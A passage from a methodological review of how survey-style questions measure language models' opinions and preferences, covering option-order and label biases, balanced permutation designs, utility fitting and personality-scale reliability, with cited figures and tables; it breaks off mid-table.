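Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the pattern that this argument predicts. Both before and after the adjustment, the models appeared closer to states whose residents had answered the census questions more evenly, and all the models ranked the states in much the same way. However, many of the differences between models that appeared with the ordinary prompt disappeared once the researchers randomised the order.

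They repeated the analysis on opinion surveys, using the Pew questions in OpinionQA with 60 American demographic groups and about 2,300 questions from international surveys with 60 national populations. Again, alignment rose with the entropy of a group's answers, especially after adjustment. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern on the Pew questions in their ordinary order. After adjustment, they concluded, alignment tracked entropy for all the models and surveys they considered. Without the adjustment, a researcher could have taken the three exceptions for real affinities with particular groups.

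### What this does to the claims of OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people on low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. They suggested that the models had learned from similar collections of internet text and so imitated similar writers. All the models they tested matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at how evenly these groups' answers were spread across the options. Low-income, moderate, and Protestant and Catholic respondents had the most even spread in the income, ideology and religion categories. People over 65 and widowed people had the least even spread in the age and marital status categories. A model with no opinions could therefore have produced the same findings.

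The original differences between groups were also small. OpenAI's base model ada had an alignment of 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with those earning $100,000 or more. A gap of that size could easily come from how each group's answers were spread across the options.

Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their whole analysis with the options of each question in one random order, and concluded that the overall trends held. For base models, the sceptical account predicts this, since the groups' own answers stay the same. Random order also reduced the differences between models. The alignment of the four base models with moderates ranged from 0.792 to 0.822 in the survey's order and from 0.800 to 0.811 in random order, so almost two thirds of the spread disappeared.

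The claim about human feedback is harder to explain away. Some of OpenAI's models had received further training based on people's judgments of their output, and these models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could also be a product of order and label biases. But the random-order check counts against that for at least one model, text-davinci-003:

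| Model and option order | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, survey order | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| ada, random order | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| text-davinci-003, survey order | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| text-davinci-003, random order | 0.639 | 0.687 | 0.708 |

With the options in random order, text-davinci-003 was still closer to liberals than to very conservative people, and the gap grew from 0.060 to 0.069. In both tests, ada was closer to very conservative people than to liberals. Both models answered the same questions in the same orders, and the researchers compared them with the same people. Differences in how evenly each group's answers were spread cannot easily explain the opposite rankings, so text-davinci-003 was probably responding to content at least some of the time.

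One random ordering per question balances the positions only roughly. Using every ordering would balance them exactly, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of the opinion surveys to save money.

### Reversed scales and written-out answers

Much of the census evidence comes from weak models and from first-token readout. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found large order effects in five much stronger models that replied in text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. For this test they used the four-option questions from a set of 180 with ordered answers, taken from international surveys in 15 countries.

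One question asks, "How important is religion in your life?" In the first version, 1 means "Very important" and 4 means "Not at all important". The second version reverses these meanings, so position and answer mapping change together. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the order the same and had the model reply with either the number of its answer or the exact text.

They placed the answers at equal intervals from 0 to 1 and compared each model's average under the two versions. They judged the size of the difference against the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. With four options, one step is 0.33, so a model's average would shift by that much if its answers moved one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions.

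All five models' answers shifted significantly when only the presentation changed, and the average often moved by more than 0.114. The researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether the distribution of answers depended on the format, and a shuffle test with 10,000 random reassignments to check the shift in the average. A study that used a single format could therefore place a model nearer to one country than another because of how it printed the scale.

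This is strong evidence against trusting answers from one ordering. It is weaker evidence about answers averaged across orderings, because Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell compared the two directions without averaging them. A model with a mild opinion and a strong bias toward the first option could show the same shift as a model with no opinion. The comparison between numbers and full text raises a separate problem, because reordering the options cannot correct for the form of the reply.

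Another of their experiments shows that results can depend heavily on which answers are offered, even when the order is balanced. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported, from forced choices between two outcomes, that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked the same model to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer every time.

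They concluded that the forced choice produced the ranking of countries. That is plausible, but the neutral answer stayed in third place throughout, as the midpoint does when a five-point scale is reversed, so the model may have chosen it for its position. If GPT-4o did choose "No preference" for its content, its answer was about as stable as a survey can produce, which does not fit the idea that its answers are arbitrary.

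The researchers found similar instability in a simulated hiring task, where models rated cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing two at a time also changed preferences on three. Varying the number of points on the scale changed them on five, though by small amounts. The researchers do not conclude that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid, and they allow that preferences may be stable in some circumstances.

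Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also got inconsistent answers when they reordered the options of cultural surveys. But the models they tested matched human cultures better when the prompt did not force a choice. Multiple-choice answers may therefore be a poor guide to regularities in a model's other output, and unstable survey answers would not mean that those regularities are absent.

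### Objections to the evidence

A census questionnaire is an odd way to look for a model's opinions. It asks for "this person's sex" without describing a person, and a model has no sex, income or commute of its own to report. Near-uniform answers might mean only that the prompt contains too little information.

This objection explains less than it seems to. Someone who knew nothing about "this person" could still say that he or she had probably not given birth in the past year, so a model that knows nothing about the individual should give the population's distribution, not an even one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including one that asked "What is your sex?" and one that told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household. The results hardly changed. On the opinion surveys too, the answers of every model they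 tested were closer to uniform than to those of any group of people. The objection still has some force for the most capable models in the study, since GPT-4 answered only the census questions.

How researchers obtain the answers may matter more. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can describe a group's distribution of answers in words more accurately than its token probabilities reproduce it. On nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human answers when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled individual answers. A near-uniform adjusted response therefore does not show that a model lacks information about a population. A sceptic can accept this, because a model can have information about how Americans answer a question without having an answer of its own.

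*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when prompted to answer as members of various demographic groups, matched fewer groups on questions where people's answers were more evenly spread, and almost none on the questions with the highest entropy. This is harder to reconcile with the entropy argument, under which a model with near-uniform answers should match people best where they disagree most. The finding is still compatible with near-uniform adjusted answers, because a model may choose confidently under each ordering and average out to uniform if its choice changes with the order. But researchers cannot assume that a chat model's raw answers match divided groups best just because its adjusted answers might.

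The simplest objection is that the models are old. Many of the 43 were base models that nobody would now use for a survey, and the most capable was GPT-4. Small models still show the problem, though. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects in all the models tested on four-option questions, which were all small open models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answers of systems built on Phi-3-mini, another small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the 0.114 that separates countries. The researchers name the model's size as a possible reason.

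Some newer models show much smaller order effects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), putting an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. In 82.7 percent of item-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, including 12 with the options reversed. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions.

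## The view that a stable preference remains after balancing

On the opposing view, a model's answer depends partly on content, and a balanced design cancels the distortion from order and labels. This can be true even when the distortion is large. A model may change many of its answers when the options swap places and still rank the options' contents the same way each time researchers average over both orders.

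### Flipping everything that should not matter

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. The models ran in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning before answering, and produced 1.35 million answers. Two dilemmas about a vet triggered refusals, so the main results cover the other 18.

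Cheung, Maier and Lieder had already found that models often say yes both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it, or say no both times. An ordinary permutation design would swap "yes or no" with "no or yes". Huang's design also swaps "approve" with "oppose", so that the same judgment requires the opposite answer. In this method, called crossed symmetrization, the researcher writes two versions of every feature that should be irrelevant, one pushing the answer in each direction, and uses all combinations equally often.

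A hypothetical model might give these probabilities to the answer that favors breaking the rule:

| Question | Answers offered | Answer that favors breaking the rule | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | yes | 0.30 |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes | 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no | 0.90 |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | no | 0.70 |

The average is 0.60, so the model slightly favors breaking the rule. To measure the pull of a word, the researcher averages the rows where "yes" is the favorable answer, which gives p₊ = 0.40, and those where "no" is, which gives p₋ = 0.80. Then

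z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.20 and b = p₊ − p₋ = −0.40.

Here z is the stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, and b is the pull, which is negative because it favors "no". Grouping the rows by the position of the favorable answer gives 0.50 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes last, so this model also has a pull of 0.20 towards the last option.

Reordering the answers would not have been enough, because the result also depended on the wording of the question. With the answers shown in both orders, asking only "Do you approve?" would have shown 40 percent support for breaking the rule, while asking only "Do you oppose?" would have shown 80 percent.

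The largest effect in Huang's data follows this pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning and the prompt offered "yes or no", its probability of favoring the rule-breaking course was 91 percentage points higher when "no" was the favorable answer. By the crossed design's estimate, 70 of those points came from the word "no" and 21 from the last position. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures are 40 and 33. When letters replaced the words, neither model showed a clear tendency to reject, so the models favored the word itself rather than the judgment it expresses. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are rough because only 43 percent of its planned sets of matched questions had a readable answer to every version.

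Both Gemini models favored the first option in the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias on those questions, but when it answered with letters, it favored the affirmative judgment by 0.42 on the same scale, regardless of which letter stood for it or where it appeared. When Huang replaced the swap of "approve" and "oppose" with two fully rewritten questions, this bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero. This kind of bias cancels only if half the questions are worded in the opposite direction. Rotating the options, as in a cyclic design, does not remove it from the average.

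### A moral scale that barely depends on the format

Removing several biases is useful only if a consistent preference remains, so Huang also measured each model's stance without yes-or-no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, in separate conversations. The prompts used two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, and both directions, so 0 sometimes meant totally unacceptable and sometimes totally acceptable. With two courses to rate, each dilemma had 24 prompts.

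The stance θ is the average acceptability of breaking the rule minus that of keeping it, after converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model rates breaking the rule 0.7 and keeping it 0.4, θ is 0.3. θ can range from −1 to 1, and in every configuration its values across the dilemmas spanned between 1.35 and 1.98 of those two points. A model that always wrote "7" would have a θ of zero on every dilemma, because it would rate both courses the same.

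For the same dilemma, the stance typically varied by about 0.14 between formats, ranging from 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the configuration. The differences between dilemmas were much larger, so the models ranked the dilemmas in much the same way whichever format Huang used. The models' written decisions and balanced yes-or-no answers also agreed well with their ratings.

A variation of 0.14 between formats could easily change the sign of a weak stance, such as a θ of 0.1, but would not change the sign of a θ of 0.8. The models may also have seen these dilemmas in training, so some of the consistency could come from familiarity. Even so, models that respond only to the layout of a question would be unlikely to produce such a wide and repeatable spread.

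### Thousands of forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that the choices of large models are coherent enough to count as a value system. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and showed them to 23 models two at a time. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

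In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report collecting ten answers for each pair in each order. If a model chose one outcome in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded a preference of 0.8 for it. A model that always answered A would choose each outcome ten times and score 0.5, the same as a model with no preference. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used a procedure that selects informative ones, about 9,000 by default.

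They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice that treats the value, or utility, of an outcome as a mean plus random noise:

U(o) = μ(o) + noise with variance σ²(o).

The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that U(x) is larger on that occasion,

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the difference in means is 0.6 and the denominator is also 0.6. The probability is then Φ(1), or 84 percent. A recorded preference of 0.5 implies equal means.

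The utility model gives each outcome one mean and one variance, which must account for all of that outcome's comparisons, so it can fail to fit a language model's choices. For example, if a language model chose the parrot over a mug, the mug over $50 and $50 over the parrot, no set of means could reproduce all three choices. Such cycles occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples for the largest language models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3 percent for simulated random answers.

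Answers that follow the option order are different from random answers, but GPT-4o's average confidence limits how common they could have been. Mazeika and colleagues define confidence as the recorded preference for whichever outcome the model chose more often, and GPT-4o's average was 90.3 percent. A pair that depends entirely on order has a confidence of 50 percent. Even if every other pair had a confidence of 100 percent, order could have decided at most about 19 percent of the pairs, so most of GPT-4o's choices must have depended on content.

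This does not show where the ranking came from. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. A model could have a consistent ranking because it reproduces what people commonly value. For a permutation design, that would still be a stable preference, though it might not predict what the model does outside a questionnaire.

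### The dispute over always answering A

In online discussions of the paper, critics objected that order sometimes influenced the answer more than content did. They took this as a sign that the preferences were weak at best, and that averaging over two orders made them look more meaningful than they were. One critic reran the released code on GPT-4o-mini and asked it to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. When the money was option B, the model chose it with 68 percent probability. When the critic swapped the options, the model almost always chose to save the person.

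The paper's first author ran the original prompt and got the life-saving option more than 95 percent of the time. When the critic reran the same prompt, the results ranged from about 60 percent for the money to about 90 percent for the person. An unstable interface may therefore explain this example as much as option order does. The critic also pointed out that the order effect can differ between questions, with one outcome chosen more often when it is option A and another when it is option B.

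A defender of the paper replied that order is only one of many things that make a utility vary, and that the Thurstonian model already has a term for variance. This reply works if the pull of order is the same for every pair. The pull then helps an outcome in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so a balanced design turns it into noise with a mean of zero. But the model has a single variance for each outcome, regardless of the other option. If the pull depends on the pair, as the critic suggested, these variances cannot fully describe it.

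GPT-4o's 92 percent accuracy suggests that this problem seldom changes which outcome ranks higher. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap between outcomes, because the accuracy score counts only which one ranks higher. The paper's claims about how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another depend on the size of those gaps. They also depend on wording, since the differences between nationalities and between religions became much smaller when the critic rewrote each option to say who would die as well as who would live.

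Mazeika and colleagues have a reply of their own, which is that always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. GPT-4o's choices between a car and different sums of money are their best illustration:

| Choice | Money listed first | Car listed first |
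|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | Car | Car |
| $3,000 or a car | Money | Car |
| $10,000 or a car | Money | Money |

Option order determines GPT-4o's answer only in the middle row, and the other two rows show that its answers depend on the amount. Something similar may explain why GPT-4o always chose "No preference" between countries when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell offered that answer.

However, the table doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. It might slightly favor one of them and have a stronger pull towards A. Huang describes this possibility with a formula for the two probabilities in a balanced pair:

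p± = logistic[(θ ± m) / s].

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, m is the strength of the pull, and s controls how gradually the choice changes as the stance grows. If m is 0.3 and s is 0.1, a strong stance of 0.8 makes the two probabilities both greater than 0.99, and the pull has no visible effect. With a weak stance of 0.1, they are 0.98 and 0.12, so the answer flips, which shows only that the preference is weaker than the pull, not that it is zero.

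Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities predicted held-out choices better when they were fitted to choices averaged over both orders. They call this strong evidence that order-dependent choices express indifference, but averaging would also improve the fit if a bias toward one position or label had overwhelmed weak preferences.

Huang's results suggest that indifference alone doesn't produce these effects. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 mini on 17 of them. But Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards "no", compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.4 mini. A weak preference allows a bias, but something else has to cause it. This makes little difference to the ranking of outcomes, since both accounts place the car between $1,000 and $10,000.

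### All 496 pairs

Mazeika and colleagues sampled pairs of options and used a fitted model to estimate the rest. With fewer options, a researcher can ask about every pair and count each option's wins. Yazan (2026) did this in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* with 32 qualities, including honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences, adapted from five psychological questionnaires about the self. The prompt asked which of two qualities a future update should improve.

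The 32 qualities form 496 pairs, and Yazan presented each pair in both orders under eight framings. The framings combine three changes to the question:

- Improving one quality either had no effect on the other or reduced it.
- The update was either for "you" or for "an AI assistant".
- Either the model or its developers would make the choice.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered with reasoning turned off, giving 496 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 31,744 answers. If a model chose different qualities in the two orders, Yazan counted the pair as a tie and gave each quality half a win. Order effects therefore move a quality's win rate towards 50 percent and cannot by themselves push it to the top or bottom.

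In the basic framing, where the model chose a free improvement for itself, honesty won 84.3 percent of its comparisons on average and care for the people it works with won 80.2 percent. Clarity about its own preferences followed at 79.8 percent. Qualities related to self-esteem won only 25.5 percent, and pride ranked last for every model.

Much of this ranking held across the framings. Yazan compared the basic framing with each of the three altered framings for every quality and model, and 26 of the 384 comparisons showed a significant difference. When improving one quality meant reducing the other, no moral quality fell significantly for any model. Letting the developers choose produced only three significant differences.

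Sixteen of the 26 changes appeared when the update was for another assistant. Gemma's win rate for satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1 to 41.9 percent, and Claude's for pride rose from 17.7 to 37.1 percent. The low rank of self-esteem therefore depends partly on whom the question is about. Each win rate is based on only 31 pairs, so smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

The ranking is more stable than the answers behind it. Claude and Qwen flipped their answers on nearly half of the pairs they had answered clearly when the qualities swapped places. Yazan asked each version only once, so some of these flips may be random variation, but the rate is still high for recent models.

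Even with that many flips, some of the results must reflect content. Claude's win rate of 17.7 percent for pride amounts to 5.5 wins out of 31. Even if all of those came from ties, which count as half a win each, pride tied 11 times and lost the other 20 comparisons in both orders. A rate near 50 percent is harder to interpret. Qwen's rate for honesty was exactly 50 percent in the basic framing, which could mean that honesty won as often as it lost or that order decided every comparison. The rate rose to 77.4 percent in the framing where improving one quality reduced the other.

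### Personality scores under 2,500 prompts

An early version of this argument concerned personality tests. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the Big Five Inventory, a 44-statement questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. (A different Huang wrote the study on moral dilemmas.) They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the statements, ten languages, five kinds of label and two directions of the agreement scale, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

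The scores mostly stayed close together. For each trait, the researchers compared the average score under each setting with the average under all the others, and only 7 of the 135 differences exceeded 0.15 on the five-point scale. The standard deviation across all the prompts was 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Scores also did not change significantly over several months of repeated testing, although OpenAI updated the model during that time. In a later version of the study, the researchers added GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B and found them reliable too.

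Some statements in a questionnaire describe the opposite of the trait, which can cancel biases and make scores look stable. This cannot explain the result for openness, where only two of the ten statements are reversed. A model that always chose 1 would score 4.2 if 1 meant "strongly agree" and 1.8 if it meant "strongly disagree". With half the prompts in each direction, the standard deviation would be 1.2, four times the observed value.

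About 3 percent of the prompts did produce very different personalities. The researchers link nearly all of these to numbered options on a scale that began with "strongly agree", and to prompts in Arabic and Chinese. They suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble connecting the numbers with their meanings in those languages. Averaging over all 2,500 prompts almost hides these failures, but a researcher who used only one of the affected prompts would describe a different personality.

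Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Song and colleagues argued that language models lack consistent personalities, and Gupta and colleagues found that different instructions produced different scores. Huang and colleagues included all three instructions that Gupta and colleagues had tested, so an easier choice of prompts can't alone explain the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each side counts as stable. Huang and colleagues averaged answers to eight to ten statements per trait and compared the variation between prompts with the variation between people. GPT-3.5 was consistent by that standard, but changing the prompt alone produced between 40 and 50 percent of the spread found among different people, which is a lot for a single respondent. A model whose overall scores pass this test can still show clear differences when someone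 compares two prompts directly or looks at answers to individual statements.

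## The view that order effects belong to the answer

The sceptics and their opponents both treat the effect of option order as an error, but they disagree about what is left once a balanced design has cancelled it. On a third view, researchers should keep the effect in their results, for two reasons. The first is that how much an answer depends on order may show how strong the preference behind it is. The second is that on rating scales, the usual order of the answers is arguably part of the question.

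### Order as a gauge of strength

An average over orderings can hide a large difference between two models. Suppose one model chooses a car over $3,000 60 percent of the time, whichever option comes first. Another chooses the car 98 percent of the time when the car comes first and 22 percent of the time when the money comes first. Both have an adjusted response of 0.60 for the car, but only the second would change its usual answer if someone swapped the options.

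Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, use this dependence on order to classify preferences. They have a model choose between options a and b in both orders, at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, where it samples from its own probabilities. The class depends on how often the model picks a, with both orders counted equally:

| Class | Share choosing a at temperature 0 | Share choosing a at temperature 1 |
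|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for a | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Indifference | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

A share of about 0.5 at temperature 0 means that the model picks the same position in both orders, so each option wins once. To show that the model could still prefer one option, Yin and colleagues imagine a model that values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 or by 5.3 to 5. If temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, option a wins 62.5 percent of the time when it comes first, and option b wins 87.5 percent of the time when b comes first. Over both orders, option b wins 62.5 percent of the time, so the model has a preference for b that its answers at temperature 0 did not show.

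The share at temperature 1, taken over both orders, is the adjusted response, so this method still needs the average. It also provides a second measurement, which shows whether order can overturn the preference.

### When order leads to the worse option

Yin and colleagues applied the scheme to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, asking the models to choose the better of two colours for a child's room or the stronger of two résumés. The options came in four tiers of quality. For GPT-4o-mini, the colour tiers ran from pale blues to near-blacks. Within each tier, the researchers looked for closely matched options, and for the colours they picked a pair in which neither one consistently won. The results therefore show how order affects close decisions, but give little evidence of how often decisions are close.

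At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time on all 12 colour pairs. The researchers then collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1 and found a significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. Four of these 13 results would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing 12 pairs at once.

One of the clearest cases is Llama 3 8B's choice between burgundy and hot pink. At temperature 1 it chose hot pink 65 percent of the time, but at temperature 0 it chose whichever colour came second. The same model favoured one mediocre résumé over another by 66 percent to 34.

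"Worse" here means worse by the model's own choices at temperature 1, since no parent or employer judged the options. The difference was usually small. In nine of the 13 pairs, the model chose its favourite only 54 to 57 percent of the time. But even small preferences are evidence against treating every order effect as harmless tie-breaking. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that a model that always answers A is expressing indifference. That reading is wrong for at least some of these pairs, though it could still be right for the other 11.

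Yin and colleagues warn that averaging over the two orders often gives both options equal scores when order effects are strong, and they recommend sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature. Their warning applies to single answers at temperature 0. If a model's interface returns probabilities, a researcher can average those over the two orders and find the same preference as repeated sampling would, using only two prompts.

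### A pull that changes direction

The direction of the order effect depended on how good the options were. The table gives the percentage of answers at temperature 1 that picked the first option. It includes Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model that the researchers tested only on colours.

| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
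| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

All the models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The colour prompts had no letters or numbers, so labels cannot explain the pattern. A correction such as PriDe assumes a similar bias on every question, so if it estimated the bias from good options, it would increase the bias on poor ones.

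A balanced average cancels this pull in both tiers and so discards the information it gives about the options. Yin and colleagues propose using the pull as a warning sign. If a model keeps choosing whichever of two candidates is listed second, both may be weak, and a person should review them. The warning sign would need some calibration, because the level of quality at which models switch from favouring the first option to favouring the second differs by model and task. With résumés, Llama 3 8B still favoured the first option in the second tier, where the other two models had already switched. The study did not test attitude questions. The nearest equivalent in a survey might be a choice among several admirable qualities or several serious problems.

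With three options, the models sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three plain colours, and Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle one of its three worst colours 83 percent of the time. As with the midpoint of a five-point scale, reversing the list would not remove this bias.

A strong order effect can also hide other preferences. Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of résumés, one from a man and one from a woman. In the second tier, it chose the first candidate 40.6 percent of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6.2 percent when it was a man. Across both orders, it chose the woman 67 percent of the time, although preferences for particular names may have contributed. In the worst tier, it always chose the second candidate, so women and men each won half the comparisons. Because the order effect there was strong enough to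 hide any gender preference, we can't tell from the 50 percent average whether the model had one.

### The order of a scale

Another argument for this view concerns rating scales. The options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" have a natural order, and each gets some of its meaning from its neighbours. If a researcher shuffles them, the respondent has to reconstruct that order before answering. On this argument, a shuffled scale is a different instrument, and averaging over many shuffled versions does not give a more accurate measure of answers on the original scale.

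Human survey answers also contain order effects, which matters when researchers compare a model with people. In the 1984 General Social Survey, 65.7 percent of people chose honesty from the standard card and 48.4 percent from the reversed one. A model that reacted to both cards exactly as people did would average about 57 percent over the two orders. Compared with the people who saw the standard card, it would seem to be off by almost nine points, entirely because of the researchers' correction for order.

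The view that order effects belong to the answer does not justify using a single order, because researchers then can't tell whether a model always picks the first option listed. Reversing a scale keeps its points in sequence, so the argument against rotating or shuffling a scale does not rule out reversal. When the human data come from one order, researchers can report the model's answers in that order as the main result and use the reversed scale as a check.

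### Three ways of handling scales in 2026

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *Stance Drift*, which studies whether a person's position survives when language models write and then interpret a message. A model receives a proposition and one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and writes an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate conversation, the same model reads the argument and picks the position it expresses. They ran this 100 times for each position on 112 propositions.

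With the scale in its conventional order, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original position with an average probability of 0.570. With the scale reversed, the figure was 0.584. When the researchers had the model interpret each argument under five random orders and averaged the results, it was 0.569. These figures suggest that order hardly matters, but the results for the individual positions differ much more:

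| Original position | Conventional order | Reversed order | Five random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.933 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| Agree | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
| Neutral | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.713 |
| Disagree | 0.310 | 0.411 | 0.355 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.784 | 0.907 | 0.680 |

Each extreme position had a higher figure when it was at the top of the list, even though the prompt told the model to avoid position biases. Reversing the list lowered the figure for "Agree strongly" by about 10 points and raised the one for "Disagree strongly" by about 12, so the two changes nearly cancelled in the average.

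The last column gives some support to the idea that a scrambled scale works differently. If only an answer's distance from the top mattered, the random-order results should fall between those from the two intact scales. Instead, the result for "Disagree strongly" was lower than both, and the result for "Agree" was higher than both. However, shuffling also moves the extreme answers away from the ends of the list, so a preference for the first and last lines could produce a similar pattern. The task also differs from an opinion survey, because the model was interpreting an argument rather than giving its own view.

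In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer American survey questions as people with particular demographic traits. They shuffled answer options that had no natural order but did not shuffle scales, so any order effect on the scales stayed in the data. Such an effect would tend to push the simulated respondents in the same direction, which may have contributed to the main finding that many real respondents had no close match among the simulated ones.

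A third approach is to copy what the human respondents saw. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that surveys thousands of simulated people, each with a written life story, and tests it on questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Pew had randomly reversed some of the scales, so that some respondents read them from positive to negative and others from negative to positive, and the researchers did the same in their prompts. The simulated answers matched the human ones better than answers based on short demographic descriptions did, but the researchers did not test how much the random direction contributed. This is still the most defensible of the three approaches for comparing models with people, because both answer the same mixture of questions.

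### Whether models react to order as people do

Using the human order would be most helpful if models reacted to it as people do, because their answers would then contain the same distortion as the survey data. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether they do in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They used six Llama 2 models, Solar (a further-trained version of Llama 2), and two versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried GPT-4, but it gave a usable answer less than half the time.

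The researchers took opinion questions from Pew and changed each one in a way that earlier research had found to shift people's answers. They tested five such response biases:

- People tend to agree with a statement, whatever it says.
- They answer differently when a question asks about forbidding something instead of allowing it.
- They favour options near the top of a written list.
- Some who would have chosen the middle of a scale choose "don't know" if the survey offers it.
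- When a scale has no middle answer, they tend to stay near the centre.

To test option order, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options in 271 questions. In one question, about how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, option A changed from "Essential" to "Not important". As a control, they also added typing errors and jumbled the letters inside words, which doesn't usually change people's answers. They collected 50 answers to each version.

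No model shifted its answers in the same direction as humans on all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the misspellings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, for example, did not shift significantly when the researchers reversed the options, but they did when the researchers jumbled letters in the same questions.

The table gives the results for option order. Positive shifts are in the direction Tjuatja and colleagues count as human. The last column shows whether a model's answers shifted more on questions where it had been less certain, measured by normalised entropy.

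| Model | Average shift, in percentage points | Correlation between entropy and size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +24.9 | −0.50 |
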